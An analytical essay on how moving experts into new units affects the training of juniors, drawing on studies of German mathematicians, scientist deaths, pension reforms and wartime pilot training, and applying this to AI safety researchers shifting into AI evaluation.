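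Waldinger traced the careers of all 690 people who received a mathematics doctorate from a German university between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by adding up the citations to articles the professor had published in leading journals from 1925 to 1932, then dividing by the eight years. A department's quality was the average score of its professors, so it changed only when a professor joined or left. He then tested whether students' results worsened more after 1933 in departments whose quality had fallen than in other departments. Policies that affected every university alike, such as the new limits on admissions, do not bias this comparison.

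The table shows the estimated effect of studying in a department that was better by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differ.

| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of the better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 points |
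| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

In every row the effect is more than half of the average. However, it is the effect of a change in the whole department, and a student could lose a supervisor without the department's average falling much.

A department's average could rise if it lost someone who scored below it. For example, a hypothetical department with scores of 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1 averages 2.4. Losing its star lowers the average to 1, but losing one of the others raises it to 2.75. In ten German departments the average rose after the dismissals. Across the country it fell, because the dismissed professors made up 18 percent of all professors but accounted for 47 percent of the citations.

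Some departments lost strong professors and others lost weak ones, so Waldinger could separate the effect of having worse professors from the effect of having fewer. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that the students of highly cited professors suffered most. According to UCLA Faculty Association's *Quality matters* (2010), which reproduces the article, Waldinger ruled out higher student-teacher ratios as the explanation.

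This seems to contradict the staffing model, in which the supervision ratio determines how many successors an organisation can train. But Waldinger's ratio included all mathematics students, and only about 8 percent of them went on to a doctorate. The departments had 224 professors before the dismissals and produced only about 43 doctorates a year, so most professors could probably have taken on another doctoral student. German mathematics had enough supervisors but few outstanding ones, while a fighter squadron may have too few people qualified to lead a formation at all.

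The students had little chance of making up the loss. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once, which made it extremely difficult to keep supervising unofficially. Replacing them usually took years because suitable candidates were scarce, appointments were slow, and the German states did not want to pay a new professor's salary on top of the old one's pension. Waldinger's data include only students who finished, so they omit any who gave up when their supervisor left.

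His comparison leaves out most of what students might have gained from the vacancies. A mathematician trained in Hamburg, which lost nobody, could apply for a chair in Göttingen just as someone trained there could. The dismissals may therefore have improved the prospects of students everywhere, and a comparison between departments cannot detect a gain that all of them shared. His estimates show that students in the damaged departments fell behind other students, but not whether Germany ended up with too few good mathematicians to fill its posts.

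### Colleagues and co-authors

The same purge had much less effect on established scientists. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) used data on all scientists at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. He compared departments that lost many scientists, or very good ones, with departments that lost few or none. He found no evidence that the losses reduced the output of those who stayed, even when the colleagues who left had been among the best in their field.

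The abstract of an earlier version, *Peer Effects in Science*, offers an explanation for the contrast. Young researchers depend heavily on their own department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it. A professor who loses a colleague can still write to people elsewhere, but a student who loses a supervisor may know nobody else to ask.

People who had worked directly with the dismissed scientists fared worse. *Peer Effects in Science*, a 2009 version of the paper, estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. The abstract of the final paper omits these figures, so they deserve less weight. Onozuka's Japanese review of the final paper, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (2012), notes that the dismissed scientists and those who stayed almost stopped working together.

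*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), a study of American medical schools, supports the finding about co-authors and uses a much larger sample. It covers 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, and 5,267 of their faculty co-authors. The economists matched nearly every co-author with a similar scientist whose own eminent co-author had not died. Compared with the matched group, the bereaved co-authors' output fell by about 8 percent, with papers in prominent journals given more weight. Counting only papers written without the star, the fall was about 5 percent.

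The decline became clear only three or four years after the death, and the co-authors' output had not recovered by the end of the data. Unfinished joint projects can explain little of this, because the last joint paper had appeared an average of nine years before the death. The drop was largest among the quarter of co-authors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's. It was no larger among those at the same institution, though the institution may have helped them make up for the loss. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

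They warn that their results concern fellow faculty members and do not measure mentoring, but two of the results bear on juniors. The decline was smaller the longer the co-author's career had lasted, and undetectable in people more than 25 years past their final degree. This agrees with Waldinger's view that people depend less on any one colleague as their careers advance. Former trainees of the dead scientist did no worse than other co-authors, but the sample excluded those who were less than five years past their degree at the time of the death, who may have needed a mentor most.

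### Who fills the gap

Losing an expert may also make room for other people's ideas. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003, some sudden and some after a long illness. It compared 3,076 narrow research fields in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 similar fields whose leading figure was still alive.

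After the death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field, and scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the field's papers, so the field's total output grew by about 5 percent, though that change could be due to chance. The number of outsiders' papers among the most cited 1 percent of all papers rose more, by almost 40 percent.

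Few of the stars had been in a position to keep rivals out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Consistent with this, the fields of the most eminent stars saw the largest influx. Outsiders moved in less where the star's collaborators held influential positions, although this result is more tentative.

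This finding gives some support to concentrating experts. An expert who dominates a subject may unintentionally hold others back, and a department that loses one may find that its work improves. But most of the people who benefited were established scientists from other fields, "not necessarily novice scientists". Their total output did not increase either, since they wrote more papers in the dead scientist's field and fewer in their own.

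Similarly, when an organisation fills a sergeant's post with a sergeant from another battalion, it moves the shortage to that battalion. American medical research could draw on thousands of qualified scientists, but in an organisation that must train its own successors, such as the Marine Corps, the gap may stay open.

### Vacancies and blocked promotion

The best evidence that juniors benefit from vacancies comes from Italy, which unexpectedly tightened the conditions for a public pension in 2011. Many people who had been about to retire had to go on working, so their jobs did not become vacant. *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues, 2023) used administrative records of private-sector workers to compare what happened to younger staff at firms where the reform delayed retirement by different amounts.

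NBER's *Wage and Promotion Impacts of Older Workers Delaying Retirement* (2021) found that younger workers' wage growth fell by 2.5 percent a year for each extra year that colleagues close to retirement stayed on average. Bianchi and colleagues found this pattern only in firms with limited opportunities for promotion. In a fast-growing firm, a capable worker can rise without waiting for anyone to leave. An armed service with a fixed number of sergeants' posts is more like the firms where older workers held back their younger colleagues.

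A German reform that raised women's early retirement age by at least three years had similar effects. Badalyan found in *Crowded Career Ladders?* that firms then promoted fewer of the women's younger colleagues and hired fewer people from outside. Middle-aged workers close to the older women on the career ladder lost most. If departures have the opposite effect, a vacancy mainly helps the deputy. The newest recruits may benefit later, once each promotion has opened the post below.

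However, the symmetry is only an assumption. A firm whose older workers stay longer than planned has to pay them and find them work, and it may save money by promoting fewer people. When a firm loses an expert to a new unit, it may not have more money for promotions, especially if it is still paying the expert's salary. Other research on the Italian reform has also produced somewhat contradictory results.

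A more basic problem is that pay and promotion don't measure how well someone does the work. The older workers the reforms kept in their jobs may have spent the extra years teaching, so a junior who waits two years longer for a post may be better at it. Pay records would show only the delay, and they could also make a hasty promotion look like a success.

### Gains now and losses later

The findings on doctoral students and on blocked promotion are compatible because they concern different people at different stages. A deputy who was nearly ready for the post benefits soon after the expert leaves. A beginner who relied on the expert is harmed, and much of the harm appears years later. A fellow expert loses little unless the two worked on the same problems, in which case the loss can be permanent.

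The study of software engineers by Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that those who sat near their teammates tended to be promoted later but more often. An organisation that looked only at the first year or two after its experts left could therefore see more promotions and conclude that the juniors were doing well.

The same study helps to explain why an expert may look more productive after a transfer. Its estimate of the output lost when teams sit together implies that an engineer who moved from a team in one building to one split between buildings would write about a quarter more programs. A new unit without juniors gets this extra output and may credit it to its own methods. The home organisation loses out, because the expert gains the time only by no longer teaching its juniors.

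In a hypothetical team of one senior person, a deputy and four juniors, the senior person leaves and the deputy takes over two years earlier than expected. If the deputy is also busy with the senior person's other work and each junior qualifies a year late, the team gains two years of the deputy's service in a senior post but loses a year of qualified work from each junior. If the deputy teaches as well as the senior person did, the juniors lose nothing and the team's development benefits from the departure. The result depends on whether the deputy was ready both to do the job and to teach, and on whether anyone takes over the deputy's old work.

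None of these studies measured both effects on the same juniors. The German mathematicians' careers are the longest record, but the comparison leaves out gains from vacancies that opened across the country. The pension studies cover the vacancies but not what the juniors learned.

### Deaths, expulsions, retirements and transfers

A transfer differs from the departures in these studies in ways that affect both the lost teaching and the vacancy.

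| Departure | Can juniors still consult the person? | Does a senior post open? | Can the person return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden death | No | Usually | No |
| Expulsion from a German university | Hardly ever | Yes, but it often stayed empty for years | No |
| Retirement | Sometimes | Usually | Rarely |
| Transfer to a new unit | Yes, if the new unit allows time for it | Only if the home organisation gives up its claim to the person | Yes, under rotation |

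Deaths and expulsions are close to the worst case for teaching. When a supervisor dies, juniors can no longer ask them questions. The harm should be smaller than Waldinger found among the mathematics students if a transferred expert keeps in touch or the home organisation hires a good replacement.

Contact from a distance probably helps other experts more than it helps juniors. In *Superstar Extinction*, co-authors at other institutions lost as much as those at the star's own, so at least some of them had been getting something valuable from a distance. Unlike those co-authors, beginners often don't know which questions to ask. The software engineers who sat apart from their teammates received less feedback, even though their teammates could still write to them.

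The expert may also stop thinking about the old work. The bereaved co-authors who shared the star's research topics lost the most, which suggests that they had depended on the star for new ideas. An intelligence analyst who moves to a cyber unit can still answer questions about the old job, but the answers will become outdated as the job changes. For a former colleague who relies on the analyst for new ideas, the move may be more like a death than their continued contact suggests.

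In other respects a transfer could do more damage than a death. A recruiter for the new unit may unknowingly pick the best teacher in a department, whereas deaths don't select for teaching ability. The new unit may also take several people from the same team within months, as the dismissals did in Göttingen, while deaths tend to remove one person at a time. The harm is probably smaller when the person who leaves is less exceptional. Azoulay and colleagues studied stars from the top 5 percent or so of American life scientists, and doubted that the deaths of ordinary researchers would have such large effects.

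An expert who may return creates a difficulty that deaths and expulsions do not. If the home organisation promises the expert's post back after three years, it keeps someone who can train juniors but can offer them only a temporary vacancy. A deputy who fills the post gains experience of the senior job, then has to step down or find another post. In an organisation with few senior posts, some deputies may leave instead, and the home organisation would then lose the expert's likely successor.

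## What happened when armed forces and governments concentrated their experts

An expert who moves to a new unit could keep teaching and later return to the old one. War is a hard test of whether this happens, because units at the front need experienced people just when training schools need them to teach replacements. The table compares six cases, most of them from wartime.

| Case | Share of experts taken | Did teaching continue? | Did people come back? | Supply of experienced people later |
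|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese naval pilots, 1941–45 | Most veterans stayed at the front | Yes, but in less and less time | Few | Mostly beginners by the middle of the war |
| US Navy pilots, 1942–45 | Many veterans went home to teach | Yes, on a larger scale | Yes | Grew |
| German transport and instructor crews, 1942–43 | Enough to shut some schools | Not in those schools | Many died | More new pilots, with much less training |
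| US Air Force drone crews, 2014–17 | Unknown, but the main school had 63% of its planned staff | Yes, with too few instructors | Units were to get regular time away from combat | 20% too few pilots in 2020 |
| US Army advisers, from 2017 | Perhaps a tenth of the leaders in combat brigades | Mainly for foreign soldiers | Yes, by design | Unknown |
| American scientists, 1940–45 | Large, especially in physics | Much less than before | Mostly | Fell, then passed its pre-war level by 1950 |

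### Naval pilots in the Pacific

Before the war, the Japanese navy trained a small number of pilots to a very high standard. An essay from the Hoover Institution ranks its aircrews among the best in the world at the time. But the navy had no substantial reserve of aircrew and no programme for training one, because its leaders expected a short war. It kept its veteran carrier pilots at the front, and their experience was lost when they died.

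As losses rose, the Japanese navy had less time and fuel to train replacement pilots. By the middle of the war it had only beginners to send, and they quickly died too. Much as Slim had said about infantry, two Japanese officers, Fuchida Mitsuo and Okumiya Masatake, later concluded that a limited number of brilliant pilots could not defeat an unlimited number of able ones.

The United States Navy trained far more pilots, to a somewhat lower standard, and put training units aboard its carriers. It also sent many experienced pilots home to teach. John Thach, for example, who had worked out how American fighters could defend themselves against the more agile Japanese Zero, became an instructor after the Battle of Midway in 1942.

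Suppose a navy has 100 veteran pilots and loses a tenth of those at the front each month. If all of them stay there, 28 are alive after a year. If the navy sends 50 home at the start to work as instructors, 64 are alive after a year, though only 14 of them are at the front. If each instructor can train ten pilots a year, the navy also has 500 new pilots taught by veterans.

Assigning veterans to train new pilots leaves the front with half as many veterans from the first day. A navy that expects to win within six months might reasonably decide not to take any from the front to train pilots who will be ready in twelve. Japan's policy was therefore consistent with its leaders' belief in a short war, and it became disastrous when that belief proved wrong. The danger of the work also matters, because the experts in the staffing model could go back to teaching when the new unit closed, but few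 would return from a unit that loses a tenth of its people every month.

The comparison between the two navies cannot show how much the choice of instructors mattered, because the United States had other advantages. American industry produced more aircraft and better engines, and American ships had radar and shells that exploded when they came near an aircraft. Japanese aircraft had little armour, so their pilots died in attacks that an American pilot might have survived. Having so many pilots also made it easier for the United States to send veterans home as instructors, which in turn helped it train more.

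The effects of the fuel shortage are easier to separate from those of staffing, at least roughly, because the worst of the shortage came later. Near the end of the war the Japanese navy was looking into making aviation fuel from pine roots, and more instructors would have achieved little without fuel for their students. But the navy had gone to war with a small elite and no reserve when it could still have trained more people. That decision left it dependent on a few hundred men, and the fuel shortage then made the mistake impossible to correct.

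### The German airlifts

In the middle of the Second World War, Germany took instructors out of its flying schools for airlifts and lost many of them. Germany's air force, the Luftwaffe, never had the resources to build a large, separate transport fleet. Many of its transport aircraft belonged to the schools, where future bomber pilots used them to progress from single-engine to multi-engine flying. Murray (1983) explains in *Strategy for Defeat*, a history of the Luftwaffe, that commanders could mount a large airlift only by taking instructors, pupils and aircraft from the schools, which in effect shut the schools down.

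The Luftwaffe used flying instructors in an airlift early in 1942, after Soviet forces had surrounded about 100,000 German soldiers near Demyansk and a smaller group at Kholm. The Demyansk airlift brought in some 24,000 tons of supplies and 15,000 soldiers, and flew out 22,000 wounded. Both groups held out until other German troops reached them in May. By then the Luftwaffe had lost 265 transport aircraft, 30 percent of the fleet it had at the end of February. Murray considers the loss of instructors worse, because the Luftwaffe could not replace them and each would have trained many more pilots.

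That November, Soviet armies surrounded the German Sixth Army at Stalingrad. The army estimated that it needed 600 tons of supplies a day. The Luftwaffe could deliver about 350 at best, even with every aircraft from the training units. Commanders near the front warned that an airlift would fail. Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, promised Hitler that it would work, and the success at Demyansk made the promise more believable. Göring's chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, agreed to the airlift and said almost nothing about its long-term effect on the air force.

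The Stalingrad airlift delivered more than 300 tons on only three days and usually delivered about 100 tons a day. Many crews were new to flying, and few had experience of Russia, which contributed to a high accident rate. By early February 1943 the Luftwaffe had lost 495 aircraft at Stalingrad. Murray singles out the deaths among instructors who taught pilots to fly on instruments, a skill they needed at night and in cloud.

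The Luftwaffe was also supplying German forces in Tunisia, and had sent 320 more transports to the Mediterranean during November. Together, the two airlifts effectively closed the schools that taught instrument flying and converted pilots to bombers. By the end of January, the Luftwaffe had lost 659 transports in them, 56 percent of the fleet it had in early November. It lost another 177 Junkers 52s, the main type of transport, in April and the first week of May. A senior German officer told a fellow prisoner that "all the instructor crews were shot down in the Junkers".

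As with the fire fighting that Repenning studied, the benefit of the airlifts was much easier to see than the harm. The Demyansk airlift had saved two army corps within a few months, while Jeschonnek had no comparable measure of the damage to the schools.

### How much of the German decline came from the airlifts

The Luftwaffe trained more aircrew by giving each of them fewer hours in the air. *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness* (2021) gives totals of 5,299 aircrew trained in 1942 and 12,164 in 1943. The number of new fighter pilots roughly doubled, from 1,662 to 3,276, but the Luftwaffe lost 2,870 fighter pilots in 1943, so it could hardly build up a reserve.

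Until late summer 1942, German trainees flew at least as many hours as British ones, but by the second half of 1943 they flew barely half as many. The gap was wider in the types of aircraft they would fly in combat, where they had a third of the British hours and a fifth of the American ones. Judged only by the number of new pilots, the training system would have appeared to be working very well.

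German training hours fell behind soon after Stalingrad, which suggests that the airlifts contributed. But the decline had begun earlier. In January 1942, before the Demyansk airlift, only 60 percent of the available fighter pilots and 47 percent of the bomber pilots were fully operational. Murray attributes this to the heavy losses of 1940 and 1941, which had already forced the Luftwaffe to shorten training to fill cockpits. Pilots with less training died sooner, so the front needed more replacements and the schools had to rush training again. RAND later projected the same kind of spiral for American fighter squadrons, but combat deaths made the German one much faster.

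The airlifts also took instructors mainly from the schools for instrument flying and multi-engine aircraft. Training for single-engine fighters got worse too. The loss of those instructors cannot explain much of that decline, but the demand for replacements probably can.

Fuel shortages helped cut training hours in the second half of 1942. The Luftwaffe had more fuel in 1943 and used it to train more pilots rather than train each one for longer. From May 1944 Allied bombers attacked the German oil industry, and the schools lost the fuel they needed. The state of the Luftwaffe in the last year of the war is therefore weak evidence of how it had treated instructors earlier. The best evidence on staffing is from bomber and instrument training in late 1942 and 1943.

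The Luftwaffe might have replaced some of its lost instructors with combat pilots, but German pilots had no fixed tour of duty after which they could rest or teach. Those who survived the early battles shot down more aircraft per mission as they gained experience. Of the 107 German pilots with more than 100 victories, only eight had joined their squadrons after mid-1942. Later arrivals had less time to reach 100, so this figure exaggerates the fall in skill. But the force still divided into a few superb veterans and many pilots who struggled even to land.

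A squadron commander would have had good reason to keep such a veteran, because the man was becoming more valuable in combat every month, while his teaching would have benefited other squadrons. The managers in Haegele's study had much the same reason to hold on to their best workers. The Luftwaffe needed a rule from above to get veterans into the schools, but had none.

Göring showed the same disregard for mechanics' skills. In early 1942 the Luftwaffe used support staff to defend airfields in Russia, which was a reasonable response to an emergency. Göring then decided that the Luftwaffe had too many support staff and formed infantry divisions from them. Untrained officers and sergeants led these divisions, which suffered disproportionate casualties. The Luftwaffe was already struggling to keep enough aircraft in working order, and it needed mechanics as well as teachers to keep up its flying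 hours.

### American drone crews

The US Air Force's drone crews are a case without most of these complications. They fly combat missions from bases in the United States, so they don't die in large numbers and they have the fuel they need. Each crew has a pilot and a sensor operator, who controls the cameras. By January 2017 the Air Force required more than four times as many drone pilots as in 2008, according to Farrell, Atkinson and colleagues at GAO.

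The Air Force measures its drone work in patrols, each keeping an aircraft over one area almost around the clock. A 2008 Air Force study recommended ten pilots per patrol. Farrell (2016) told a Senate subcommittee in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* that the Air Force actually used between 7 and 8.5, because commanders kept asking for more patrols. Even ten was probably too few, since the study had left out some of the squadrons' flying and administrative tasks.

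With 700 pilots, the Air Force could keep 70 patrols going at the recommended ten pilots each, or 100 at seven each. The second option is tempting because commanders would notice the extra 30 patrols immediately, but it would take away time that pilots could have spent training, teaching or resting. By February 2016 the ratio had risen to 9.4 pilots per patrol. A senior general had directed that ten should be the minimum, but officials said the Air Force was not enforcing this because it was short of people.

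GAO auditors found effects on training both in drone units and at the main drone school. In a sample of records from seven drone units, only 35 percent of pilots had completed the training for all their missions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2015. The sample was not representative of the whole force. The training squadrons at the main drone school, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, had 63 percent of their planned staff in March 2015. An official at Air Force headquarters told GAO that this was a key reason for the shortage of pilots across the service. A service short of pilots, in turn, has few to spare as instructors.

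The Air Force filled many of the gaps with temporary staff. In 2014, 42 percent of its drone pilots had come from crewed aircraft, or straight from training for them, and served only one posting with drones. By March 2016 the share had fallen to about a third. This rotation meant that the drone units kept losing pilots at about the point when they might have started to teach.

The US Army took a different approach to its shortage of experienced drone pilots, waiving the entry requirements for about 40 percent of the pilots who attended its instructor course between late 2012 and February 2015. This filled instructor posts, but some of the instructors had less experience than the Army considered necessary. The Army told Farrell in 2016 that it had dealt with the underlying causes, but it did not give GAO the information needed to confirm that the waivers had stopped.

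### The Air Force's remedy

In January 2017 the head of the Air Force approved a policy to protect time for training. Drone units had been in a constant surge since 2007, fighting and training at once. Under the new policy, a unit would do only one at a time. When away from combat, its members could train for new missions, qualify for more senior jobs, attend professional courses and take leave. The Air Force planned to apply the policy fully by 2024.

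This is a stronger protection than a duty to teach one day a week, because a unit that is not on combat duty has no missions to put ahead of its lessons. But if each unit spends a third of its time away from combat, the Air Force needs 50% more units to fly the same number of patrols. The Air Force could not free people to train until it had trained more people, which helps to explain the long delay.

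Progress by 2020 was poor. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020) found that the school at Holloman had been short of instructors since 2016, and that officials had temporarily shortened the course to cope. The official number of instructor posts was also too low, so the school could have filled every post and still been short of instructors. The Air Force had based that number on a 49-day course from 2009, but the course had since grown to 83 days. If the need for instructors rises in proportion to the course's length, the official number covered only about 59 percent of the posts required.

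The Air Force was then short of 332 drone pilots, or 20 percent, according to Shephard Media's *USAF RPA training falls short*. Instructors were one bottleneck, but the service had also met its target for new drone pilots only once between 2015 and 2019, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted. Its sensor operators could also find well-paid private jobs. GAO's auditors wanted a measure of whether recruitment and retention were on track to make the policy work, and the Air Force only partly agreed.

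The Air Force gave drone missions priority over its schools year after year, and the schools weakened much as they would have if a new unit had taken their instructors. Because nobody set out to gather the best drone pilots in an elite unit, the case is better evidence about what happens to teaching under pressure than about the merits of elite units. It also shows how slowly an organisation recovers, even in peacetime with bonuses, political attention and a formal plan.

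### Advisers for foreign armies

In 2017 the US Army created the Security Force Assistance Brigades as permanent units to advise foreign armies, partly so that it could stop taking leaders from its combat brigades at short notice. In Iraq and Afghanistan it had often formed teams of advisers by removing officers and sergeants from combat brigades and leaving their junior soldiers behind.

Each advisory brigade has about 800 people, most of them officers and sergeants. The Army created five in the regular force and one in the National Guard. A combat brigade has more than 4,000 soldiers. If a third of them are officers or sergeants, the five regular advisory brigades need about as many leaders as three combat brigades. The Army had around 30 combat brigades at the time, so the new units would have taken roughly a tenth of the combat brigades' leaders if they had recruited only from those brigades.

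The Army asked for volunteers for its advisory brigades, offered them a $5,000 bonus and expected them to return to ordinary units after a few years. Advisers get plenty of practice at teaching, which could make a returning sergeant a better trainer. While he is away, however, he is teaching foreign soldiers, and an advisory brigade has few junior American soldiers who could learn from him.

General Mark Milley, then head of the Army, gave another reason for creating the advisory brigades. In a major war, the Army could add junior soldiers to one and turn it into a combat brigade much faster than it could build one from nothing. On this view, the advisory brigades are a reserve of experienced leaders, which is useful only if the combat brigades can also train their own sergeants in the meantime.

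The 82nd Airborne platoon that lacked squad leaders in 2020 may have lost them to the advisory brigades, to special operations forces or to both. A fair assessment would compare the permanent advisory brigades with the earlier practice of breaking up combat brigades for each deployment, rather than with an Army that had no advisers. A steady, predictable loss of sergeants may do less harm than repeatedly taking them from whichever brigade is available.

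### Wartime science in the United States

The largest civilian case is the American research effort of the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, run by the engineer Vannevar Bush, paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicine and weapons. Leading scientists left their departments for a few large laboratories. One of them, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on radar and had nearly 4,000 people at its peak.

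In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the President, Bush warned that the country would come out of the war with too few scientists. He put the deficit at about 150,000 students who would have earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology but for the war. He also cited an estimate that by 1955 the country would be short about 17,000 people with the advanced degrees needed for original research.

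These figures mostly reflect the loss of students to the armed forces, not the concentration of experts. Bush blamed the armed forces for calling up nearly every physically fit graduate student who was not doing war research, and for keeping young people from starting science degrees. Universities would have produced fewer scientists even if every professor had stayed. The professors' absence may have made the shortage worse, but the estimate cannot show by how much.

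The supply of new researchers recovered quickly after the war. American universities awarded about 3,300 doctorates in 1940, about 2,000 in 1946 and more than 6,400 in 1950. These totals cover all subjects, so they are only a rough guide to science. The government paid for millions of veterans to study and kept funding university research. The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, and many of its scientists went to universities, where they could teach the growing number of students.

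Bush's projection was therefore too low, though he was partly arguing for funding that then helped to raise the total. The higher total by 1950 did not replace the people who would have qualified in 1944, so someone looking in 1955 for a scientist with ten years' experience would still have had fewer to choose from.

The laboratories had effects that lasted for decades. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies patents from wartime research contracts across American counties and fields of technology. Where the wartime office had funded more invention in a field, inventors kept producing more patents in that field until at least the 1970s. High-technology firms and jobs also grew there. Gross and Sampat think the wartime work started local clusters, which then attracted more researchers and companies.

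This is the best evidence among these cases for bringing experts together, and it points to a benefit the staffing model leaves out, which is that a concentrated group can attract newcomers who want to train there. But the war moved money as well as people, and the money may have mattered more. A cluster may also grow by attracting researchers from elsewhere, so its success does not show that the places they left were unharmed. Patents measure invention, not teaching, so a department can lose its best teachers without any change in its county's patent count.

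### Famous cases and ordinary ones

These cases are all well known, so they cannot show how often concentrating experts causes a shortage. Historians write about the Luftwaffe's schools because Germany lost the air war, and auditors examined the drone crews because Congress was already worried about them. An air force that lent out a tenth of its instructors and got them back a year later would attract little attention. The Seedcorn scheme, which sent British aircrew to allied forces, is a rare success that left good records.

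These cases are more useful for showing how a shortage can happen. The link between the German airlifts and the closed schools does not depend on a statistical comparison, because the same aircraft and instructors could not be in both places. To estimate how many later losses this caused, a historian would have to compare pilots from schools that lost many instructors with pilots from schools that lost few. The Air Force could make a similar comparison between drone crews who took the shortened course and those who took the full one.

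The danger is also smaller than the wartime cases suggest for organisations whose experts do safe work and can return. The drone crews' situation is closer to ordinary working life, and the damage there came from several years of always putting urgent work before teaching.

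## Where senior AI safety researchers work, and how many are moving to evaluation

In 1942 Charles Portal could settle the dispute over the Pathfinders because both sides answered to him. Nobody has that authority over researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They work for AI companies, nonprofits, universities and governments, and they choose their own jobs. If many experienced researchers choose the same kind of work, it will be because that work pays well, attracts funding or seems most urgent to them.

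In 2026 the sudden demand is for AI evaluation, which means testing what an AI model can do, how it behaves, and whether its developer's safeguards work. Organisations that specialise in evaluation correspond to the new unit, and the rest of the AI safety field corresponds to the home organisation. This includes alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

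Most terms of transfer are hard to impose in AI safety because nobody commands the field. An air force can order its pilots back after three years, but a researcher who leaves an alignment team for an evaluator changes employers, so the old team can't refuse the move or expect the person back. Funders have some influence, because they could make teaching a condition of a grant. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, estimates that only a few dozen people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that they already have too little capacity.

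### How many researchers there are

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model. By 2025 there were about 600. These are rough estimates that depend on who counts as working on catastrophic risk. They presumably exclude someone who studies biased hiring software, for example.

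The total does not show how many of the 600 were senior, but the growth rate gives a rough ceiling on how many had long experience in the field. If growth was steady, the field had about 170 researchers in 2020 and 280 in 2022. Even if none of them had left, fewer than three in ten researchers in 2025 would have had five years' experience in AI safety, and fewer than half would have had three. The number of senior people could be higher, because some newcomers bring years of research experience from elsewhere and need little supervision, or lower, because not everyone with five years' experience can train others.

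The share working in evaluation is also hard to work out. METR, the best-known independent evaluator, had 35 staff in August 2026, equal to about 6 percent of the 2025 total. This gives a sense of scale but not the actual share, because METR's staff include operations and policy people, and evaluators also work at other nonprofits, in government and inside AI companies.

### Too few people to supervise beginners

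In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for newcomers to AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies, among others. John Teichman, who carried out the interviews, concluded that many talented juniors were entering the field but that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Even organisations with the money to hire could take on only as many juniors as their senior staff could supervise, though the interviews produced no figure for how many juniors each senior person could supervise.

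Organisations responded by hiring people who needed almost no supervision. They gave most weight to recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would take up scarce supervision. Juniors therefore struggle to get hired because they lack the experience a job would give them. Fellowships help, but a typical project lasts three months, which some organisations found too short to tell whether a researcher can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

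AI tools seem to be increasing the demand for senior people. According to Teichman's report, experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and produce work that someone else has to rewrite. The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If that happens, some of the posts where people learn the job will disappear. This is still a forecast, made by people whose own working methods had changed completely in three years.

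MATS Research describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also raises money to train junior researchers, so it has an interest in showing that the field needs better training, though a shortage of mentors is equally a reason not to fund more fellows. Some of the larger organisations did not fit the pattern, because they clearly had room to grow but could not get approval for new posts. If a senior researcher left one of these, it might lose less teaching, because others there had time to spare.

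The April 2026 review reached the same conclusion about senior researchers. It is not a fully independent check, because it relies partly on Teichman's interviews, but it also cites research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies research managers, who supervise other researchers' projects, as especially hard to find. According to the review, a great research manager need not be a great researcher. If so, other researchers may lose less teaching when an evaluator recruits a brilliant researcher than when it recruits a good manager.

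### More than 2,000 fellows a year

The review also indicates how many beginners need supervision. It projects that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The projection is approximate, as are the acceptance rates, which come from the review author's unpublished research.

These numbers are very large for a field of about 600 researchers. If each fellowship lasts three months, between 500 and 625 fellows are in training at any one time. If only the 170 to 280 people with several years in the field could supervise them, each would have about two to four fellows, as well as any juniors in their own team. Some fellowships last six months, and if all did, the load would double. The true load is probably lighter, because the field has grown since 2025 and some mentors work outside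 the group that Transformer counted. Many programmes take fewer fellows than they have room for, so a lack of mentors cannot be the only limit on their size.

The larger problem comes after the fellowship, when fellows need a job with someone to learn from. Of those who took part in MATS before 2025, 80 percent went on to work in AI safety. Fellowships in general probably do not do much better, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which gives several reasons why they may do worse. Even if only half of the 2026 fellows stayed, at least 1,000 people would be looking for posts in a field that had about 600 full-time researchers a year earlier. Some will find work in security or policy, and others may take a second fellowship, in which case the total counts them twice. But existing teams could not give most of the 1,000 a supervised research job.

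AI safety has far more beginners than it can train, so recruiting more of them would do little to increase the supply of senior researchers. This differs from the earlier cases, in which the Marine Corps ran short of juniors as well as sergeants, and the US Air Force missed its target for new drone pilots nearly every year.

### How METR competes for staff

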